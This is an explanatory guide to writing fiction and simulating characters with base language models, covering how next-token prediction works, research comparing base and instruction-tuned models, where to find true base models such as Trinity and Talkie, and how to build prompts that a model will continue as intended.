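# Simulating characters and fiction with base language models through prompting

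## What a base model does with a prompt

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict how a piece of text continues. Its training text includes web pages, books, forum threads, song lyrics and program code, and it has not yet been trained to answer questions or keep to one voice. Given the first page of a ghost story or half of a quarrel between two sisters, it writes what comes next. People who want fiction or characters from it therefore write the opening of a document and let the model continue.

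Most people have only used instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots. These are base models trained further to answer requests in one assistant's voice. Habits learned from chatbots, such as politely explaining what one would like, work poorly with base models because of how base models produce text.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives a probability to every possible next token xᵢ given the tokens before it. After "The captain looked out at the", a model might put 30% on "sea", 10% on "horizon" and 3% on "rain", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens, nearly all with probabilities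 close to zero.

To generate more than one token, a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. A base model treats the person's prompt and its own output alike, as the text so far. Two runs from the same prompt can differ at the first draw, and because every later draw depends on the earlier ones, they may produce quite different documents.

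The probabilities come from pretraining. At each position in the training text, the network outputs a distribution over the next token, and the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average penalty. The penalty has no term for truth or helpfulness. If a phrase in the training text has two continuations that are equally common, predicting 50% for each gives the lowest average penalty. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that lowering the average penalty is equivalent to lowering the divergence between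 the model's distribution and that of the training text. In the ideal case, with representative data and training run to convergence, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies with which people write each continuation.

### A question is also the start of a document

Suppose the prompt contains only the question "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" Many kinds of document contain that sentence. The continuations below are invented, but a base model could reasonably produce any of them.

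| Document the question might belong to | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Household-hints column | Blot it at once with a dry cloth, working from the edge of the stain inward. |
| List of common questions | How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth? How do I clean a cast-iron pan? |
| Forum post | I know there are a hundred threads on this, but I already tried hot water and now it's worse. |
| Crime novel | That was all the note said. Marian turned it over, looked at the body, and went to find the salt. |
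| Web page | Posted in Cleaning. 14 comments. Share this article. |

Only the household-hints column answers the question, because such columns contain answers, and a base model won't necessarily continue the prompt that way. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a real example of the list. It explains that the company's base model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to perform the task a user has in mind. When the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the published GPT-3 sample was a series of similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, began to tell the story of people going to the moon.

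A continuation can also start with an answer and then drift to other topics. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Web pages that list facts about a year look like this. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

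In Lambert's account, developers turn a base model into an assistant by first continuing its next-token training on text made up only of questions and good answers, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. They then collect human preferences between pairs of answers, train a second model to score answers by those preferences, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. For InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that all this took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Nearly everything the assistant draws on was already in the base model, though the tuning greatly changes which parts of it appear in the output.

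A prompt can make a base model more likely to answer questions, without further training, by placing them in a document where questions get answered. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. When given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the question appeared in a short passage describing a conversation between a user and an assistant who solves problems. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every question even without added text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's developers included question-and-answer text in its pretraining data. If so, a recent model labelled "base" may still tend to answer questions, and testing it with a few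 bare questions can help reveal this before someone relies on it to simply continue documents.

### Why prediction rewards inferring the writer

The author of a document is consistent, at least for the length of a page. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Very few people believe this, but to predict the rest of the sentence well, a model has to favour what someone who does would say next, because the text so far suggests that such a person is writing.

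Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia simple enough to inspect. It has three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, who lists propositions chosen at random from those they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small language model on them.

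Suppose the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. A predictor that ignores authorship must spread its probability over both sets, while one that has identified an A-type author can rule out half the candidates and double the probability of each of the others. That lowers the penalty given earlier by 0.69 for every proposition. The trained model did learn the distinction. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple linear classifier recovered the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token is one proposition, that is about the best possible accuracy, since one in sixteen O-type authors will happen to draw all five propositions from the same set.

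Real text is much messier, and Andreas is careful not to generalize too far from the toy case. His paper opens with GPT-3 output in which one sentence says that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and the next says that she always made it for them as a child. No coherent author would write both sentences. He claims that models *sometimes* infer *partial* representations of a writer's beliefs and aims, and that these representations then shape the text that follows.

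### The mixture formula

Kang and colleagues write the idea as a formula. Let c be the context, meaning all the text so far, let u be a possible next utterance, and let z be the state of a possible speaker: who it is, with what beliefs, mood and goals. For a finite list of speakers,

p(u | c) = Σ_z p(u | c, z) · p(z | c).

The probability of an utterance is a weighted average of the probabilities that each possible speaker would say it, where each speaker's weight is how likely that speaker is given the text. Kang and colleagues write this average as an integral because speaker states vary continuously. If the text could come from either a forum post or a novel, the model should continue it as a forum post on some runs and as a novel on others. It should not blend the two styles, because a blend would be a poor prediction of either.

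In a simple example with two possible speakers, a forum writer starts with 95% of the weight and a Victorian novelist with 5%. Period phrases, such as "I own I was much affected", make up 20% of the novelist's phrases and 2% of the forum writer's, so they are ten times more likely in the novelist's writing. By Bayes' rule, each period phrase in the text multiplies the odds on the novelist by ten. The odds start at 1 to 19 and become 10 to 19, then 100 to 19, then 1,000 to 19. Together with the 20% and 2% rates, these odds determine how likely the next phrase is to be a period phrase.

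| Period phrases so far | Novelist's share | Chance that the next phrase is a period phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 34% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 84% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 98% | 19.7% |

After one period phrase, the forum writer is still ahead by nearly two to one, but after three, the novelist is almost certain. The phrases have the same effect whoever supplied them. If the model happens to produce a second period phrase itself, the novelist's probability rises from 34% to 84%, and the voice may stay in the nineteenth century from then on. Andreas describes generation in general the same way, with the model starting out uncommitted to any set of beliefs and the speaker taking shape token by token. A modern phrase can also shift the odds back. If it is ten times likelier to come from the forum writer, a single one after three period phrases returns the novelist to 84%.

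The arithmetic assumes that the phrases are independent once the speaker is fixed, which is seldom true of written text. A forum writer who quotes a paragraph of Dickens produces a dozen period phrases in a row, and together they may provide little more evidence than the first alone. Three phrases from one quotation might leave the probability of the novelist nearer 34% than 98%. A period phrase, a period date and a period publisher, each from a different part of the page, come closer to three independent pieces of evidence.

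### How far real models follow it

The formula describes what an ideal predictor of human text would do, but some evidence suggests that trained networks don't carry out anything like this calculation. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of its data carries no information. For example, a Bayesian who gives 60% to heads on the next toss of an unfamiliar coin must also give 60% to heads on the toss after that, averaged over the possible results of the next toss. The language models they tested violated this property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

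Looser versions of the idea have better support. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes an experiment with text that a model had produced in three different roles. Under the prompt for the matching role, the model's loss on the text (the same penalty as in training) was low from the start. Under a plain prompt, it began high and fell towards the matching level over several dozen tokens, as it would if the weight were moving from the default speaker to the one in the text. The paper calls this Bayesian reading speculative. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that a pretrained model has no known starting weights over personas, so there is no correct answer against which to test its updates directly. For someone writing prompts, the formula is reliable for predicting which way a piece of evidence will shift the weights,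 but poor for predicting the exact percentages.

### Simulator and simulacrum

The *simulator* is the model that generates the text, while a *simulacrum* (plural *simulacra*) is a character or process that appears in it. A widow, her lodger and the narrator in a ghost story are all simulacra produced by one simulator. A simulacrum need not be a person, since a base model will also continue a table of tide times or the moves of a chess game.

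The distinction matters most when drawing conclusions from the output. If a schoolboy in a story gets his long division wrong, the model may be correctly predicting a schoolboy's mistake, so the error doesn't prove that the model can't divide. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on the work of people who disagree to hold its own belief about any given proposition, because beliefs belong to the individual writers it models in context. Instruction tuning makes the distinction less clear, because one simulacrum, the assistant, now appears in almost every context. Kang and colleagues say that the personality part of z in the formula becomes largely independent of c. Researchers still dispute how well the word "simulator" describes what happens inside either base or instruction-tuned models.

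### The first users, in 2020

The practice of writing fiction this way spread in the summer of 2020 through OpenAI's programming interface and the game AI Dungeon. OpenAI (2020) opened the interface to GPT-3 in private beta on 11 June. Given any text, it returned a completion meant to match the pattern, and people with access were soon using it for parodies, poems and simulated conversations with dead people. AI Dungeon, a text adventure by Nick Walton in which players type whatever they like, had appeared in December 2019 using the older GPT-2, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). In July 2020 Walton gave paying players a version based on GPT-3, which could keep a story coherent for hundreds of actions, according to AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade*. Many people used the game to find out what GPT-3 could do. Walton, posting as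 nickwalton00 (2020), warned them that it was a poor test because his company had trained the model further on its own dataset and the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2.

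## Choosing between a base model and an instruction-tuned one

People who wrote fiction with GPT-3 in 2020 had to use a base model, because InstructGPT did not yet exist. Most publicly available models are now assistants, and the easy way to get a character is to ask one of them to play it. To use a base model, a writer has to find one and then write a document for it to continue. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that base models produce a range of writing closer to that of human authors, but give the writer somewhat less control over any single continuation.

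### The Berkeley comparison

In September 2026 Kang and colleagues published a direct comparison of the base and tuned versions of seven open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. From part of a real conversation (the context), each model wrote eight continuations predicting what a person would say next. The conversations came from Reddit threads, two large sets of people's chats with AI assistants (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), MultiWOZ, where people look for restaurants and sights, and DialOp, where one person helps another plan a trip. The first three collections supplied 1,024 contexts each, MultiWOZ 807 and DialOp 306.

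The base models received only the transcript, ending with the next speaker's label and a colon. The tuned models received the transcript and an instruction to continue naturally as the user.

One of the measures is perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty described in the previous section. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Kang and colleagues computed perplexity for the real person's writing and for the model's own. A model that had learned exactly how people write would have about the same perplexity on both.

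MAUVE compares whole collections of text. A separate model turns each utterance into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, a program sorts these lists into clusters, and the score measures how similarly the human and generated utterances are distributed across the clusters. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two collections are statistically indistinguishable. A model scores lower if it writes things people rarely write or leaves out things they often write, so it can't score well by repeating one very plausible reply. The last column below is the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight continuations are really different.

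| Reddit results | Perplexity, human comments | Perplexity, own comments | MAUVE | Distinct continuations out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, tuned | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, tuned | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

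The tuned Qwen3 model predicts its own comments almost perfectly but assigns very low probability to human ones. The gap is much smaller for the base models, which assign somewhat lower probability to their own comments than to human ones. Tuning also changed Mistral far less than Qwen, so the choice of model matters as well as whether it is tuned.

On Reddit and both sets of assistant chats, the base models above 10 billion parameters scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, while the tuned models scored 0.41 to 0.90. The lead shrinks in task-oriented conversations. Base models scored 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp, and on MultiWOZ the tuned Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.75, above its base model's 0.71.

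A conversation in DialOp also shows the difference. The traveller has ten private wishes, including COVID-conscious places with outdoor seating, and the helper opens by asking how the traveller is today. The real person said they were all right and thanked the helper. The base model wrote "I am doing great. Thanks." The tuned model wrote that it was good, that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations, and that COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating would be best. In a story, the same habit produces a character who states the contents of their character sheet as soon as they appear.

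Tuned models stated 2.8 to 6.6 assigned wishes per utterance, as counted by an annotating model, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people. Kang and colleagues found that base models tend to paraphrase a wish while tuned models repeat it in the assigned words, which inflates the tuned models' count and explains part of the gap.

Another test by Liu and colleagues labels each MultiWOZ turn by its function (requesting, informing, thanking) and compares how often people and models produce each sequence of functions. On sequences of three, most base models came closer to people than their tuned versions did. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose tuned models came slightly closer than their bases on sequences of three and clearly closer on single turns. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data already included question-and-answer text. That would narrow the gap between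 the two versions, but it wouldn't explain why the tuned one came closer to people.

The comparison has limits for anyone writing fiction. None of the five collections is fiction, and all are in English. The largest model has 24 billion parameters, and each test covers a single utterance. The tuned models also received only a minimal role-play instruction, and a more careful prompt might have brought them closer to the human replies.

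### Experiments and short stories

Evidence from psychology supports the same conclusion. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. In one task, people see compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to indicate whether each is an English word. The researchers measure how much probability a model gives to the key the participant pressed.

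Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted people better than its tuned version in almost every pair. The average differences are small, 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but in the Qwen family the gap has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The tuned models' more deterministic answers can't alone explain the gap, because their single best guess would then be right as often as the base model's, and it wasn't. Adding the participant's age, nationality and similar details to the prompt made almost no difference to either kind of model. Further training doesn't in itself make predictions worse. In tests by Binz and colleagues, Centaur, a model trained further on human responses, predicted people better even on tasks it had not seen.

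In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on fiction. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, 230 workshop stories and 100 stories from a self-publishing site at four points between 40% and 90% of their length. They then had a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue the stories, both as a base model and after each of three tuning stages. A classifier labelled the emotion in every sentence, and other programs measured shifts of topic and the spread of styles. The table gives the *New Yorker* results.

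| Measure | Human endings | Base model | Fully tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences of conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences of surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model writes varied melodrama, while the tuned model writes calm, even prose with little variety. In Li and colleagues' percentages, the tuned model is closer than the base model to human writers on conflict and surprise, and about equally far from them on neutral sentences, although they say that tuning moves the emotions further from the human level. The tuned models were also closer to the human amount of drama in the three other model families they checked. Conflict, surprise or curiosity appeared in 41% of sentences in the human *New Yorker*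 endings, compared with 55% to 68% for those base models and 33% to 39% for the tuned ones.

A more serious problem for imitating an author is that the tuned model finished stories in nearly the same style whether the first half came from *The New Yorker* or a self-publishing site. By a standard measure of stylistic distance, the two most different human collections were 0.61 apart, but no two sets of continuations were more than 0.01 apart after tuning. The base models received bare text while the tuned ones received an instruction, so some of the change after the first stage may come from the prompt. No readers judged the endings.

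The loss of diversity also shows up when one prompt is run many times. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied it with 53 prompts from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, each with 50 human stories for comparison. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 responses per prompt with versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On story prompts, the base model's 16 responses were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones by the Vendi score, compared with about 2.6 for the tuned models. The training data affected which stage reduced diversity most. Averaged over 15 kinds of task, a reasoning version trained on the output of just two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity at the first stage. A version trained on more varied sources lost 38% at that stage and more later. Turning off the reasoning text before the answer restored very little diversity,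 and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change at generation time can fully restore it.

### What tuned models do better

The same experiment supplies strong evidence for tuning. In pairwise comparisons, the tuned models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, was itself a tuned model and may favour its own kind of prose, and the sampling settings were not the ones recommended for the base model, but the margin is still very large. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the two earlier tuning stages, kept all of the base model's variety on these prompts and won only about half of their comparisons. The tuned model is the better choice for someone who needs one competent story from one attempt, while the base model offers a wider selection to someone willing to read sixteen and keep one.

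Base models are also worse at keeping to a speaker's goals. Kang and colleagues report that these models sometimes go completely off topic and can lose track of a speaker's long-term intentions. In one MultiWOZ conversation, the speaker had to ask for a college to visit, along with its phone number, postcode and area. The human asked for all of this, but the base model asked only for a college. Because of this weakness, Kang and colleagues also tried having a tuned model pick from a base model's candidates.

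The gap is widest when the request is precise. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Of these, 115 give a fictional character and a situation, and request a line the character might speak. On these and similar writing tasks, OpenAI's tuned GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90, while the two small base models tested scored about 13. Underwood and colleagues found that the tuned models still exaggerate, using "thees" and "thous" where no Victorian would have and portraying women as excessively pious.

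Some researchers try to combine the strengths of both kinds of model. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes a method that generates text by switching between a base model and a tuned one, and marks the passages the base model wrote. The method then trains a tuned model on the marked text so that it learns when to write more freely. Human raters found the trained model's output more creative than an ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of comparisons.

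### Finding a base model that is really a base model

Developers do not always release their base models. Binz and colleagues note that the newest Qwen generations include no large base models, and the older Qwen2.5-72B best predicted people's behavior in their tests. A model labeled "base" may also have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

A base model can have been trained on many questions with helpful answers before any separate tuning stage begins, because developers often change the data towards the end of pretraining. For most of the run, the model learns from a broad mix of text. Developers then lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and often switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. They call this annealing or mid-training. According to VentureBeat, instruction data is typically added in the later phases of pretraining.

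The American company Arcee AI has released models from both sides of that line. Its *Trinity Large* announcement describes a model with 400 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active per token. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens, before annealing and with no instruction data. *Trinity-Large-Base* is the same model after the full 17 trillion. Its page describes it only as coming before any instruction tuning, which is a weaker claim than having no instruction data. Arcee AI has also released a smaller early copy, *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*.

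| Base model | Parameters | What to know |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 400 billion, 13 billion active | No annealing and no instruction data |
| Trinity-Large-Base | 400 billion, 13 billion active | Longer training, including annealing |
| Trinity Mini Base Pre-Anneal | 26 billion, 3 billion active | Saved before a final mix heavy in mathematics and code |
| Olmo 3 7B base | 7 billion | Published training data, so anyone can look for chat text; has had mid-training |
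| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | Best at predicting people in psychology experiments; its family answers bare questions readily |
| Mistral Small 24B Base | 24 billion | Among the closest to human comments on Reddit |

The large Trinity models are hard to run at home because all 400 billion parameters have to be in memory, even though few are active at once. At the usual two bytes each, the parameters take up about 800 gigabytes. The smaller Trinity model needs about 52 gigabytes.

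Even TrueBase has been exposed to chatbot output. People have been posting it on the web since late 2022, so any recent crawl contains some, whether or not the developer adds more on purpose.

The first check, described in the previous section, is to ask the model a few bare questions. A second check is to start a document where an assistant wouldn't belong, such as an angry letter or half of a quarrel, and generate ten continuations. Tidy reconciliations, closing morals and offers of further help are signs of assistant text. A third check is to put the special markers of a chat format around a question. If the model replies in a polished voice and closes its turn with the correct marker, it has almost certainly trained on formatted conversations.

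Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can also repeat the perplexity comparison. On Reddit comments, every base model that Kang and colleagues list assigned lower perplexity to human text than to its own, and every tuned model assigned higher. But the result depends on the text. On DialOp, the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 base models also assigned higher perplexity to human utterances than to their own, while the Llama and Mistral base models did not. That fits the suspicion about Qwen's training data but doesn't prove it.

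### Talkie and other models of old text

One way to keep chatbot output out of the training data is to train only on text written before chatbots existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) distinguishes such a model from one prompted to imitate an earlier period. A modern model prompted to write a letter from 1910 was also trained on histories of the First World War and a century of historical novels.

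To isolate the effect of the old text, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on recent web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. *Chronologic* tests both models. One version of the test measures whether a model gives more probability to a genuine period answer than to several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that ask for a piece of writing, Talkie's base model chose correctly 24.9% of the time and the twin 13.6%. On missing phrases and sentences, Talkie scored 39.5% and the twin 18.2%. Talkie scored higher than every other model tested this way, including one more than five times its size.

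When models have to write the answers themselves, the order reverses. Talkie's base model scored 12.6 on the writing tasks, its tuned version 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 71.4. Given how scores in this test track human preferences, a reader would choose GPT-6 Astra's answer over the tuned Talkie's about 69% of the time. But the questions are written as instructions, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. The base Talkie scored just 1.5 when it had to write missing phrases and sentences, so much of its failure is probably due to the format rather than its knowledge of the period.

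Talkie is also imprecise about dates. Its base model's answers read on average as if they were written 30 years after the requested date, compared with 13 years for the tuned version and 4 for GPT-6 Astra. Underwood and colleagues suggest this is because later decades, when publishers printed more books, dominate its training text. On a separate measure of resemblance to authentic period writing, the base Talkie scored 32.6 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 23.7. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored 88.4 after further training on period text, but that training made it worse at filling in missing passages.

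Some later information also gets into the old text. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, because misdated documents and later editors' notes can get through the filter. Scanning errors are a bigger problem. In their experiments, a model learned only 30% as efficiently from raw machine-scanned text as from the same text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

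For period fiction, the base version of Talkie is the purer choice. Levine and colleagues built the chat version from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to score its replies and hold practice conversations with it. An earlier, smaller Talkie spoke in lists after this process. Even so, the chat version has not become a standard modern assistant. Breen reports in *Talkie Persona Library* that its normal answers to "Who are you?" include historical people and professions.

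Both versions of Talkie are free to download under a permissive licence, according to *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026). The page for a converted copy, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, lists a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words for the prompt and continuation together. That is enough for a title page and a scene, but not for a long life story. TypewriterLM, presented in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has a context window four times as large and a 1913 cutoff. It is otherwise a weaker tool for writers, scoring 36.1% on a test of picking the sensible continuation of an everyday passage, compared with 49.8% for Talkie and 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a general model from 2019. Both Talkie and TypewriterLM need prompts with a simple scene and a short plot.

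## Building the document that the model will continue

To get a particular text from a base model, a writer has to produce a document in which that text is the most probable continuation. The prompt also has to make other continuations improbable, which people used to chatbots tend to miss. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, recommend a prompt that fits the desired continuation and is inconsistent with undesired ones.

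A prompt writer can check a draft by rereading it as a stranger would and listing what could follow it besides the intended text. If an unwanted continuation is likely, the document needs to be changed.

### Tightening a prompt step by step

Reynolds and McDonell demonstrate the method on a translation. Their first prompt is the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The model most often fails by adding another French sentence, which is a sensible prediction because passages that need translating are often longer than one sentence.

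| Version of the prompt | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Instruction, then the French sentence | The French passage continues |
| A line break after the sentence | The passage may run over several lines |
| "Translate this French sentence to English" | More French is less likely, but nothing marks where the sentence ends |
| Quotation marks around the sentence | The passage may be a dialogue with several quoted lines |
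| "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the next line | Little except a bad translation |

The last version works without the word "translate" because almost any reasonable continuation after the label "English:" is an English version of the line above. Reynolds and McDonell also tried the narrative sentence "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". It constrains the continuation in the same way and adds that the translation is flawless.

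### Description, proxy and demonstration

A prompt can directly describe the text to be produced, as "translate" and "a short ghost story" do. Such descriptions are short and rely on the model having already learned what usually follows those words. Reynolds and McDonell also count the two language labels in a translation prompt as description, because the labels call up a familiar task without explaining how to do it.

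A proxy, meaning a known figure or stock situation, can convey several wishes at once when they are too complicated to describe. Reynolds and McDonell suggest putting a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand, whose names imply a whole outlook. They also consider someone who wants thorough, simple explanations and wants to be told about their mistakes. Stating these wishes as instructions might produce a comic dialogue in which an increasingly exasperated expert says the person is always wrong. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities, and the model is more likely to maintain them. For fiction, a solicitor's letter to the family of a dead client implies formality, restraint and money.

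Proxies also bring associations that the writer didn't choose. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, and left the person's name for GPT-3 to fill in. When the question was how humankind should make advanced AI safe, GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk. It then wrote that the narrator was surprised and had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

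Lecture slides from Princeton University show how much the surrounding document can change a model's answer. They reproduce an example from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, in which GPT-3 is given a question about great investments with no risk at all. The answer was gold, silver and cryptocurrencies after a "conspiracy" prompt, buying a house after a "blog post" prompt, and "no comment" after a "helpful" prompt.

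The remaining method is demonstration, in which the writer supplies finished examples and the model adds another. It suits unusual formats and styles that are easier to show than to describe. Its weakness is that the model processes the examples as one continuous text, so it can treat three samples meant to be separate as episodes of one story.

### The early tests

OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 did much better on many tasks when the prompt included solved examples, and many people concluded that the model was learning the task from the examples. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that the examples mostly helped it recognise a task it could already do. They tested this on French-to-English translation with two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0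 to 100.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the labels with no examples scored higher than OpenAI's format with ten. On Babbage, they scored slightly lower than that format, although the masterful translator prompt beat it. Adding one example to the labels lowered both models' scores by more than five points. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3's output treated the example's meaning as relevant to the next sentence, as if both belonged to one narrative. With ten examples, the scores returned to about the same level as with none.

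When OpenAI's prompt without examples failed, GPT-3 often hadn't attempted a translation at all. It wrote another sentence in French instead, or a row of underscores for a student to fill in. These scores therefore partly measure how well the prompt conveyed the task.

The experiment covered only one task, and OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not run that many examples, and even their reruns of OpenAI's shorter prompts did not fully match OpenAI's scores. The experiment is good evidence that layout can help as much as ten examples, but it doesn't show that examples are useless.

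*GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (Sabeti, 2020) tested how a prompt's introductory line affects the story GPT-3 writes. Every prompt had the same invented title, "They Come From The Earth", and the same invented author, John Vickersonik. One introductory line described an award-winning short story, another described a short story, and a third read "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:". The fourth began "Here is a short story from", and Sabeti expected it to give the worst results. Sabeti ran each prompt until GPT-3 had written five stories, leaving out four of the 24 attempts because they produced something else, such as a summary or a copyright notice.

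The stories broadly followed the expected order. In one "award winning" opening, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". The narrator of a "plz enjoy" story promises "I am not going to lie about it" and gets confused about the dates. Under the fourth prompt, a girl named Katy finds black things moving in the dirt, and scientists come to her house and identify them as cockroaches.

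The results overlap a good deal, though. The award-winning prompt also produced three monsters under a barn, one with a voice like gravel, while the fourth prompt produced a decent opening about a hunter with a can of beans. Sabeti predicted the order and was the only judge, so the test is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

Details of the frame also turn up inside the sampled stories. Three of the five award-winning openings use the title as their first sentence, and one has a ten-year-old narrator called John Huckleberry Vickersonik.

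Advice on including an author's name or an editor's note in a story prompt still rests largely on practice with GPT-3, because researchers testing newer base models have mostly studied other things. In 2025 Liu and colleagues varied only the text around mathematics questions, and in 2026 Kang and colleagues didn't vary the frame at all. Neither group measured the effect of those details on a story.

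### Forms of document

Longer prompts usually copy an existing form, because its conventions convey some of what the prompt would otherwise have to state. The table gives six forms that work for fiction and characters.

| Form | What it establishes | Where the prompt stops | Common trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Several people, short informal messages | After the next speaker's name | The model writes everyone's messages |
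| Interview transcript | One person talking at length, with someone to steer | After a question and the interviewee's label | Polished, public answers |
| Encyclopedia entry | Consistent facts about an invented person or place | After a heading such as "Early life" | No scenes and no voice |
| Anthology | The style, length and shape of a complete piece | In the first sentence of a new piece | Plots and names from the samples |
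| Dated diary | One private voice, with time passing | After the next date | Days that all follow the same pattern |
| Collection of quotations | Many voices on one subject | After a year or an opening quotation mark | Clichés and real quotations |

A writer can also combine two forms in the same document, such as an encyclopedia entry on the history of an invented town followed by a resident's diary. The diary can then refer to streets, employers and a flood that the entry described. The entry's dry style affects the continuation less when several days of the diary come between them.

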